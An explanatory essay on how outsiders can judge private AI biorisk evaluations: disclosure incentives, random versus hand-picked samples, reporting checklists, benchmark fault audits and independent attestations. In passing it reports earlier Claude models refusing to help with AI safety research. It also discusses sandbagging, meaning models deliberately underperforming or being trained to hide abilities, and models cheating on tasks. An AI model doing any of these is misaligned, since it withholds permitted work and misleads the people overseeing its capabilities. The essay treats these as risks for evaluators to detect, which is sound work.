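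In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that when someone with an interest in the result decides what to show, readers can infer the truth from silence. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of suite, with fault rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and every owner can prove its rate at no cost. Readers might at first assume that a silent owner has the average rate, 20%. Owners with rates of 0% and 10% would then disclose them to look better than average. The average among the remaining silent owners would be 30%, so owners with a rate of 20% would disclose too. That would raise the average to 35%, and owners with a rate of 30% would follow. Only owners with a rate of 40% would have nothing to gain by disclosing, so readers would correctly infer that rate from silence.

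This reasoning, known as unraveling, fails when some owners have a legitimate reason for silence. Suppose that half the owners at each rate can't disclose anything because their items are hazardous. Unraveling then stops early because the silent group includes some excellent suites. Owners with rates of 20% or less disclose if they can. Those with rates of 30% and 40% stay silent, and readers assign every silent owner the group's average, which is about 24%. This makes the bad suites look better than they are and the excellent suites with hazardous items look worse.

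The excuse covers only information that is actually hazardous, though. If an evaluator also withholds harmless facts, such as how it selected its examples, the original argument applies, and readers can reasonably assume that those facts are unflattering.

The best few results picked from a larger pool can tell a reader more than the same number chosen at random. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) studied when this happens. One of their applications is an exam in which the candidate chooses which questions to answer.

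To see why, suppose experts rate how relevant each item is to the threat, and the ratings within a suite follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single random item's rating is typically about 10 points off the suite's average. The highest-rated of ten random items will be about 15 points above the average, but its rating varies less from one draw to another, with a standard deviation of about 6. A reader who knows that the item was the highest-rated of ten can subtract 15 points and get a better estimate of the suite's average than a single random item would give.

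The result depends on the shape of the distribution and on how the owner selects items. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection harms the reader if the ratings have a longer upper tail, as in an exponential distribution, because the best item's rating may just reflect unusual luck. If the owner shows items that passed a minimum rating, instead of the best of a known number, the reader learns less than from random items, even with a normal distribution.

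The reader also has to know the size of the pool. If the owner showed the best of 200 items and the reader thought it was the best of ten, the reader would overestimate the suite's average by about 12 points. Even then, a hand-picked sample can't test for faults such as wrong answer keys. A key is either right or wrong, so the best five items would probably all have correct keys even if many others in the suite were wrong.

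Real readers may not make these corrections well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment, based on an earlier version of this theory, in which participants playing researchers could manipulate a sample to win approval from participants playing evaluators. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

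A test's owner should publish randomly chosen items where possible. Otherwise, it should state how many items it chose from and what it was looking for.

### The EU's five random samples

Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company's Model Report to include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and companies that sign it must write a Model Report before releasing such a model.

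The samples can be a model's answers or trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. The company must also include any trajectory that matters for understanding a risk. It must supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports, asks for them.

The public doesn't get the samples. Companies send the full report to the AI Office, and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, and companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

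Companies can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. The Code has no exception for information hazards, so the Office could receive hazardous biology questions in full, through a secure channel if it specifies one. Smaller companies can give less detail where their size requires it. The Office can also let a company acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late. The company must send an interim report in the meantime, but that report doesn't have to contain samples.

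For the hypothetical suite, the AI Office would get five random items from all 200, and on average three of the five would be hazardous. If all five were sound, the Office could conclude only that the fault rate was below about 45%. The right to request more items is much more useful. The Code doesn't define "sufficiently large", but based on the table above, the Office could ask for 13 items to rule out a fault rate of 20%, or 51 to rule out 5%.

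Five samples are also too few to find rare behaviour. If a model cheated in 5% of its attempts, a random sample of five would contain no cheating 77% of the time. The duty to include important trajectories helps, but only if the company has noticed them and admits they are important.

The measure has two other gaps. First, it calls for inputs and outputs, which needn't include the answer key. Companies must describe how they scored the test, but to find an error in the key, the Office might have to request the key or get an expert to solve the item. Second, the company draws the sample itself, and the measure doesn't require it to prove that the sample was random or that it was the first one drawn.

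Someone also has to read the samples. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's lead drafters said the AI Office had too few staff and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A biologist who spots one bad item among five and asks for 50 more would probably do more good than a long list of samples that nobody reads.

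### METR's public tasks

METR's suite is a useful real example because METR publishes a few tasks and a lot of data about the rest. The suite measures how well AI agents can work alone, mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity. That ability is relevant to dangerous capabilities such as escaping human control, although most of the tasks are harmless individually. The main reason to keep them private is contamination.

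Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Time a human expert needs | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | A small subset |
| RE-Bench | 7 | About 8 hours each | The tasks, with the solutions in compressed files |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Examples |

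According to a footnote, METR doesn't share most HCAST tasks, to reduce the chance that AI systems are trained on them by accident or on purpose. The footnote describes the public tasks as a "small subset" but doesn't include their number or the rule for choosing them, so readers can't treat them as a random sample or calculate a margin of error from them.

An accidental sample can misrepresent the suite it comes from. RE-Bench's seven tasks are day-long research projects, but 66 of the full suite's 170 tasks take a person half a minute or less.

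Kwa and colleagues list five example tasks, each with a description and the time it takes an expert. The tasks range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to an eight-hour job of speeding up a financial program. Because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate different lengths, readers can't use them to estimate the suite's fault rate, but the times show where each example falls in the suite's range.

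METR also groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to families with many tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks come from 46 families. Like the question variants in LABBench2, tasks in the same family aren't independent, so the owner of a suite with families should first draw families at random and then draw one task from each.

METR publishes results, but not contents, for the tasks it keeps private. The chart on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows each task's length and the selected model's success rate on it, and readers can download the raw data. The HCAST contributor used METR's data to reproduce its main results without seeing the other tasks, and also found that the trend hardly depended on tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

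The contributor had seen only one task closely, the one they wrote, but still found a mistake in METR's data. It listed the task's easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10. One odd task doesn't discredit all 170, but noticing it required access to both the data and the task.

METR also acknowledges limits in how it selected its tasks. Its revised suite has 228 tasks, and METR thinks the new ones come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it did not have "a rigid selection criteria". With the revised suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Random noise and new software explain some of the change. (METR corrected a separate statistical mistake in March 2026.) Readers could have learned what was in the suite from a perfectly random sample of its tasks, but not that another reasonable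 suite would give a noticeably different estimate.

### What to publish with the sample

The hypothetical evaluator can make its 40 published items much more informative by adding a page of facts about the whole suite. If it keeps the descriptions broad, these facts should not help an attacker or a developer that wants to game the test.

The page should start with the number of items on each topic and how many of them are publishable. From the table of five stages, a reader could see that the published items come mostly from the early stages and allow for that. But the table also shows where the hazardous items are concentrated, which could give an attacker a hint. If naming a stage would reveal a promising step, the evaluator can call it "stage 4" in public and give regulators the real name. If even that reveals too much, the evaluator can publish only the totals for each topic.

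Readers also need the distribution of difficulty, because very different distributions can produce the same average score. Suppose that human novices average 60% on a suite of 200 items. Perhaps about 60% of them solve each item, or perhaps all of them solve 120 easy items and none solve the other 80. In the second case, a model that scores 65% has solved at least ten items that no novice solved, which is much more worrying than scoring slightly above the novice average. A simple chart of the number of items in each band of difficulty would distinguish the two cases.

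The evaluator should state whether it measured the difficulty or estimated it. METR reports that it has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its revised suite that take eight hours or longer, and relies on estimates for the others. Difficulty for people is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. On METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the evaluator has results from several models, it can add a second chart based on those results.

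The selection rule should be specific enough for someone else to repeat. For the hypothetical suite, it could read: "We numbered the 80 publishable items, drew 40 at random as a held-out set and published the other 40. We drew once and replaced none." The evaluator should give the reason for any replacement.

Finally, each published item should have a difficulty percentile, meaning the share of the whole suite that is easier. The note beside the baking item might be:

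> Ten amateur bakers tried this item and six solved it. It is harder than 35% of the 200 items in the suite.

Even a hand-picked example is useful if the evaluator reports its difficulty percentile within the suite. If an expert finds a 90th-percentile item trivial, about 90% of the suite is even easier, and the test is probably too weak to show that a model is dangerous. If a 10th-percentile item is already hard, a high score on the suite is impressive.

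An evaluator that can show only a few items could therefore pick one near the 10th percentile and one near the 90th, which together bracket 80% of the suite. Five random items would bracket about 67% on average. Random items are still better for finding faults, so it makes sense to publish some of each and label which is which.

The percentiles should cover all 200 items, including the hazardous ones. If the 40 published items had a median percentile of 30, readers would see that the hidden items were harder. They would still have to trust the evaluator's percentiles, but an expert could challenge a suspicious one by trying the item.

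## Judging a test from its report, and what changes when reviewers see the items

Few evaluators publish 40 full items. Most readers of a system card get the name of a test, a chart and a few paragraphs of explanation. A reader who knows which details to look for can catch some weak claims from these, but other faults are visible only in the questions.

### What to look for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, works as a checklist for readers as well as developers. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

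| Group | Criteria | What the reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model; the scores that would rule the capability in or out; an example item with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of items; the answer format; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model; the safeguards that were on; the prompts, tools and computing budget |
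| Performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and what help they had, or why there weren't any |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; a forecast; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones, so usually no more than 23 apply to any one test.

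A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point if it also includes most of the further details. For the criterion that asks for an example test item, a question with a sample answer earns half a point, and a full point also requires a note on whether the item is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. The details must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

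A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if its report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, received them and includes that party's attestation. The rule is sensible because it lets developers protect hazardous material without giving them credit just for calling something hazardous.

STREAM's main limit is that it grades the reporting and not the test. On some criteria, a report can earn full marks by stating that nobody did a check, such as reviewing the answer key. A report on the hypothetical suite of 200 items could therefore get a perfect score even if 40 of the answer keys were wrong.

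After finding the details, the reader still has to judge them. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024), a review by one of STREAM's co-authors, provides two useful questions to start with. When a developer claims that a model can't help with a dangerous task, is the test clearly easier than the task, and did the model clearly fail it? The test supports the claim only if the answer to both is yes.

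An outsider could combine those questions with the checklist like this:

1. Work out which claim the test supports, and whether a high or a low score supports it.
2. Compare the score with the threshold and with the scores of people who took the same test.
3. Look for anything that could have held the score down, such as active safeguards, missing tools or an unfinished version of the model.
4. Use the number of items to estimate the margin of error.
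5. Read the example item and check whether it is typical.
6. For each missing detail, ask whether the worst plausible answer would reverse the conclusion.

The last step keeps the reader from treating every omission as equally serious. Suppose novices score 60% on a test. If a model scores 20%, it hardly matters whether the test has 100 items or 150. But if the model scores 58%, the number of items matters a lot, and so does an extra hour of work on the prompts.

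### Grades for three reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose the reports partly for their detail. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately and settled their disagreements with the third analyst's help. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before they finalized the grades.

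OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion.

The graders helped write the standard, so they may be stricter than other readers about what counts as missing. But their examples show that the omissions can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden an improvement.

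Google DeepMind's chart gave margins of error but no human scores, so readers could learn only that the new Gemini was better than the old ones. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.

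Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example question, readers couldn't tell whether models had to give facts or plans. But they could work out from the number of questions that a score of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way.

Reporting on AI tests is generally thin. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These differences suggest that a single developer's score is less precise than its decimal places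 imply.

Longer reports don't necessarily solve the problem. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, but the blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

### Reading one test in a 2026 system card

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights, or learned parameters, as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. The models differ in which questions they answer and who can use them.

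One of its tests, developed by OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, measures knowledge of biological risks. OpenAI scored each model on its most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and refused 9.4% of the questions, while Astra scored 63.3% and refused 29.2%. Because safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer correctly, OpenAI also calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts refusals as correct. That score was 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold for "High" capability.

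Readers can tell without seeing a question that Astra's 63.3% is a poor measure of its knowledge, because two models with the same weights scored 15 points apart. Comparing that score with the 80% threshold would be badly misleading. This is why STREAM calls for reports to state which safeguards were on.

The result also depends on how refusals are scored. If they all count as wrong, GPT-Rosalind-6 falls 1.7 points short of the 80% threshold. OpenAI counted them all as correct, which adds 6.7 points. The model would reach the threshold if it could correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it refused. OpenAI's choice was cautious, and it went against the company's commercial interest in a lower rating.

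The numbers leave other questions open:

| Open question | Why it matters | A sentence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many questions are there? | With 100, the 5-point margin over the threshold could be luck. With 500, luck is unlikely. | "The test has N questions." |
| What does 80% represent? | It could be an expert's score or just a round number. | "Biologists with PhDs averaged X% on the same questions." |
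| Did anyone check the answer key? | A wrong key can move the score in either direction. | "Two outside experts checked every answer and disputed N." |
| Why is the adjusted score 85.0%? | Adding the 9.4% of refusals to 78.3% gives 87.7%. | "We measured refusals per attempt, but adjusted the score per question." |

The last sentence is only a guess at the explanation. The refusal rate might count individual attempts, while the adjusted score counts only questions where refusal was the most common response. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion here, but a reader could ask OpenAI about it without requesting anything hazardous.

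A redacted example would also help show what kinds of questions the test contains. Even with all this information, a reader couldn't tell from the score whether knowing the answers would let someone make a weapon. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine the potential for biological harm.

The more important gap concerns which claim the test supports. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the threshold on three of four tests after the adjustment, so OpenAI's decision to keep its High rating is well supported. But that rating also means that OpenAI doesn't place the model at Critical, the next level up, and a score of 85% on a test with a threshold for High does little to rule out Critical. The most useful addition would be a sentence stating which results would have led OpenAI to choose the higher rating.

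The evidence for that might come from other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests. Some involve predicting what altered proteins do, and these sound closer to designing something new. A reader checking the rating should start with those and spend less time on the knowledge test.

On the same day, OpenAI also corrected Astra's score on World Class Bio, a test run by SecureBio, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that Astra had used web search in the original run, but the models it was compared with hadn't. The error was small, and outsiders couldn't have found it from the score, but they could have if OpenAI had listed which tools each model had.

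Readers can sometimes learn a lot about a test from a short description. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Readers can infer that the model probably hasn't memorized the answers, because the results are unpublished, and that 21 results are too few for fine comparisons. If OpenAI scored each estimate as right or wrong, the standard error of the overall score could be as much as 11 percentage points, or more if results from the same academic tend to be related.

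### What reviewers found without the items

Righetti's 2024 review looked at OpenAI's claim that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, couldn't give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI argued that such work requires hands-on laboratory skills. It was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before that was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests:

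| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Righetti's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory protocols | 74.5%, or 81% for the final version | About 79%, with Google | The model roughly matched the experts |
| Gryphon's test of practical knowledge | 69.1% | Not reported | Nobody could tell whether the model had failed |
| Cloning Scenarios, on planning DNA experiments | 39.4% | 60%, with specialized software | The model did worse, but the test may be harder than what a novice needs |

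Righetti concluded that the tests didn't show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk. He found the expert scores for ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios because FutureHouse, the research organization that created those tests, had published them. He had no such scores for Gryphon's private test, so he could criticize only its missing baseline.

He also noticed that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart for Cloning Scenarios had scored 39.4%, on a test that he understood to have 41 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%, but 13 out of 33 does. OpenAI may have used fewer questions or averaged several runs. An outsider can do this arithmetic on any report that gives the number of items.

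A comment on his post shows how little a test's description can reveal. The creator of BioLP-bench, which also tests finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, complained that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could score very differently on BioLP-bench. Someone replied that BioLP-bench might just be harder, since human experts and o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA. The creator then pointed out that GPT-4o and an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. A harder test would explain why both models scored lower, but not why the gap between them grew so much in relative terms. Two tests with almost the same description may measure somewhat different things, and the reader needs to see questions from both to find out why.

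OpenAI later addressed at least one of these weaknesses, whether or not in response to Righetti, by using an open-ended version of ProtocolQA in its o3 report. OpenAI described this version as harder and more realistic. Most scores in the o1-preview report came from a near-final version of the model. OpenAI's December 2024 report on the full o1 model had a similar problem. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi found that the report was largely not about the model OpenAI had released.

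In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found no published information about biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic had published the most, but parts of its account were hard to interpret. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon with or without help from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That implies a threshold of 125%, which no one could reach unless scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores.

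Ho and Berg also questioned ProtocolQA's design. Its creators inserted errors into public protocols and asked models to find them, but a real attacker could just read the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought existing tests captured too little of the physical work, such as the skills people learn only by doing an experiment and the difficulty of getting a laboratory.

They nevertheless largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and weak tests can support that claim, though they wouldn't have supported a claim that the model was safe. Anthropic had said in its report that it wasn't sure how its test results translated into real-world help, and that it was funding longer studies to find out.

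The more recent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) similarly combined agreement with criticism. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to conclude that its model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But they objected that this conclusion depended mostly on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

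The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic hadn't brought out the model's full ability on a task about designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated from the pay of comparable scientists that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, and the estimate doesn't show that the model would have done better with more. Raising the allowance and seeing whether the score changes would be a cheap way to check.

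Their strongest objection was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, though it had given other organizations a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. When the evidence is mainly expert opinion, readers have no data to reanalyze. METR found a similar weakness in Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the tests had become too easy for the models, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

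All these reviewers found missing baselines, unclear thresholds and doubtful elicitation, but none could report that a particular hidden question had the wrong answer.

### What turned up in the questions

People who can read the items often find serious faults. FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its mathematics test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which ask models to fix problems in real software. *Deep Ignorance*, discussed earlier, looked for shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions.

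| Test | Items the figure covers | Fault | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | The answer conflicts with published research | About 29% |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions | Three models could pick the answer without reading the question | 32% |
| FrontierMath | All problems | Errors that Epoch AI addressed in June 2026 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that models often failed | The automated checks reject correct solutions | At least 59.4% |
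| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | Flawed tasks | About 30% |

Only WMDP was designed to measure knowledge related to weapons, and even its questions are proxies. The other four tests cover academic knowledge, mathematics and programming, so their fault rates can't be used as estimates of the fault rate in a hidden biology suite. But they show that prominent tests by capable organizations can contain many faulty items.

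The percentages aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI chose the 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified because models kept failing them, and models are more likely to fail faulty problems. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the full test. The rate for the full test could be higher than 16%, since the other 362 problems may also contain faults, but this sample doesn't show that it is 59.4%. The test is called "Verified" because human software developers had already reviewed it, so even a test that has been through expert review can have many faults.

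FutureHouse's audit included a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid. Many people would call this a trick question with a wrong answer. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam later reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, which is much lower than 29% but still nearly one question in five.

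The way the organizers selected questions probably made this worse, because they wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. If the organizers drop every question the models solve, they keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the fault rate rises from 5% to 21%. The same could happen to a dangerous-capability test if its owner keeps replacing items that new models can solve, unless experts recheck the remaining items.

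The errors in FrontierMath are the closest parallel to a hidden suite, because most of its problems were private. Outsiders had been reading scores on the test for more than a year before Epoch AI published the correction, but they could not have identified the faulty problems from those scores. The 42% figure includes any error that the update addressed, so it doesn't mean that 42% of the results were wrong.

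Test faults that reject correct answers make a model look less capable, as the 40 wrong answer keys did in the earlier example. Comparing the model with a human baseline offers some protection, because people who take the same test lose points on the same items. A threshold that experts set in advance doesn't offer this protection.

Shortcuts have the opposite effect, making models that exploit them look more knowledgeable than they are. All three models that *Deep Ignorance* used were right on 405 of WMDP-Bio's questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently among four options. A human baseline won't correct for this if people don't notice the shortcuts.

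Righetti also cites findings that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used public test of general knowledge, were free of errors, and only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a public graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers. A reader who sees a score of 69% on a private biology test should therefore consider that the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

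Outsiders can sometimes detect signs of faulty items from scores alone. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models' scores on several biology benchmarks, including WMDP's, levelled off well below 100%. If increasingly capable models all stop improving at around 85%, the remaining 15% of items may have wrong or ambiguous answers. Those items may instead be very hard, and only someone who reads them can tell.

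Results for individual items help reviewers decide which items to examine. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed benchmarks item by item and found that many tasks no longer helped distinguish between models. Recent gains came mainly from difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An average over all tasks would have made that progress look smaller than it was.

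Reading the models' answers can also change how reviewers interpret a result. SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, went through transcripts from a 2025 study in which language models had failed to improve novices' laboratory work. One explanation was that novices lacked practical skills that are hard to put into words. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice, so missing skills weren't the only barrier. Readers who saw only the headline result could easily have missed that a better model might remove the part of the barrier caused by bad advice.

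The hypothetical evaluator could use this to make a limited inspection more useful. It could give each of its 200 items a random number and publish a table of which models and experts solved which numbers, without the items' text. If strong models and most experts failed the same 15 items, outsiders couldn't tell why, but they could ask an independent expert with access to the suite to read those 15 first. A developer that had logged the questions might also use the table to match numbers to questions, so the evaluator should leave out the order of the items and the exact time of each run.

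## Letting an independent party see the full suite

An expert who reads the hidden items can find wrong answer keys that outsiders can't find from the scores. The suite's owner, which may be a developer or a separate testing organization, shows the expert the items in confidence. The expert then publishes an attestation, a signed statement of what the review found. Readers still have to trust the expert, but the expert didn't write the test and, ideally, gains nothing from a good result.

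### How to arrange the review

The owner first has to decide whom to admit. For the suite of 200 items, two biologists who can recognize a wrong answer key and one person who knows how AI tests go wrong would probably be enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries use for sensitive reviews, including staff screening, on-site reading rooms, logs of who opened which file, and accounts that expire automatically.

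A reading room is worth the inconvenience because a reviewer who takes home 120 hazardous items could leak them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers should also agree not to work for any developer whose models will take the test, since they will know the answers.

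Next, the owner and the reviewers agree on what the reviewers will see:

| Material | What a reviewer might find in it |
|---|---|
| Items and answer keys | Wrong answers, shortcuts and missing topics |
| Transcripts of the model's attempts | Refusals, cheating, and correct answers that the grader rejected |
| Prompts and scores for every run | Weak elicitation, or a report that gives only the lowest of several scores |
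| Tests that the owner ran but left out of the report | Results that contradict the published ones |
| The report without redactions | Cuts that change its meaning |

Transcripts also let the reviewers confirm they are reading the items the model answered, not a version the owner has since corrected.

Readers can easily overlook tests that a developer leaves out of its report. Suppose a model's ability is right at the threshold, so it has an even chance of scoring below the threshold on any one test. If the developer runs four independent tests, the chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The developer could then report only a test with a low score.

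Finally, the two sides agree on what the reviewers may publish. The owner should be able to remove hazardous details from the attestation, because a reviewer could include one by accident, but not to block the attestation or change its conclusions. If the reviewers think the owner has cut too much, they should be free to say so without revealing what was removed.

### A model attestation

Suppose Model X solves 104 of the 200 items, or 52%, which is below the rule-out threshold of 60%. It solves 52 of the 80 publishable items and 52 of the 120 hazardous ones. An attestation might read:

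> We reviewed the 200-item laboratory-troubleshooting suite and the owner's report that Model X scored 52% on it. We read all 80 publishable items and 60 of the 120 hazardous ones, with their answer keys and Model X's answers. We drew the 60 at random from the owner's full list and replaced none. We found wrong answer keys for one publishable item and three hazardous ones. We estimate that about six of the 120 hazardous items are faulty, and we can rule out more than 12 with 95% confidence. Even if Model X deserved another point on 12 hazardous items and the one publishable item, it would score 58.5%, which is still below the threshold. The items cover all five stages of the procedure in the threat model, but they test only written advice, not whether a model can guide a novice through an experiment as it happens. The owner gave us records of every run of Model X on this suite and of two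 biology tests that it left out of the report. Neither contradicts the published result, but we can't confirm that no other tests exist. The published items are easier than the hidden ones, as the owner's report states. We disagree with one redaction. The owner withheld the number of hours it spent on elicitation because it considered the figure hazardous. We consider it a trade secret at most, and readers need it to interpret a score this close to the threshold. The other redactions do not mislead. The owner paid us a fixed fee in advance and gave us ten working days. We have no other business with the owner or with Model X's developer. The owner could remove hazardous details from this statement but could not block it. It removed one sentence, which does not affect our conclusions. We did not test Model X ourselves, and we can't rule out that it underperformed on purpose.

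The limit of 12 faulty items comes from the hypergeometric formula. If 13 of the 120 hazardous items were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain three or fewer of them only 3.7% of the time. With 12 faulty items, the chance is 6.3%, so the reviewers can't rule out 12 at the usual 95% confidence level.

Giving the model all 13 points is harsh, but it quickly shows whether the faults could reverse the conclusion. If Model X had scored 54%, the extra points would have raised its score to 60.5%, and the reviewers would have needed to read the remaining 60 items before supporting the owner's claim.

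The paragraph about other tests is the weakest part of the attestation because the reviewers can inspect only the records that the owner admits to having. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a partial remedy. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm in writing, including that nobody had trained the model to hide certain abilities and that METR could get roughly the same performance from it as Anthropic's own staff. The developer of Model X could confirm in writing that it had disclosed every relevant test and had not trained the model on any of the items. The developer could still lie, but a false signed statement would be much harder to excuse than an omission.

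### Reviewing a test or bringing a second one

If a developer has trained its model to fail a test, a reviewer may not notice. The items and answer keys would look sound, and the model's wrong answers might look like ordinary mistakes. An outside evaluator with its own private suite is more likely to notice, because the developer can't train a model to fail questions it has never seen.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both run private tests, such as CAISI's PortBench. Outside testing can also bring out behavior that a developer sees less often. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of earlier Claude models that sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had not found these refusals a significant obstacle in its own work, but they were especially common in the UK institute's tests.

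The drawback is that the public must now trust two hidden tests. Government evaluators have less reason to want a particular score, but they can still write a wrong answer key, so a private government suite needs a reviewer as much as a company's does.

When the two tests disagree, scores from other companies' models can help explain why:

| | Developer's suite | Evaluator's private suite |
|---|---|---|
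| The developer's own model | 50% | 68% |
| Average of three similar models from other companies | 66% | 67% |

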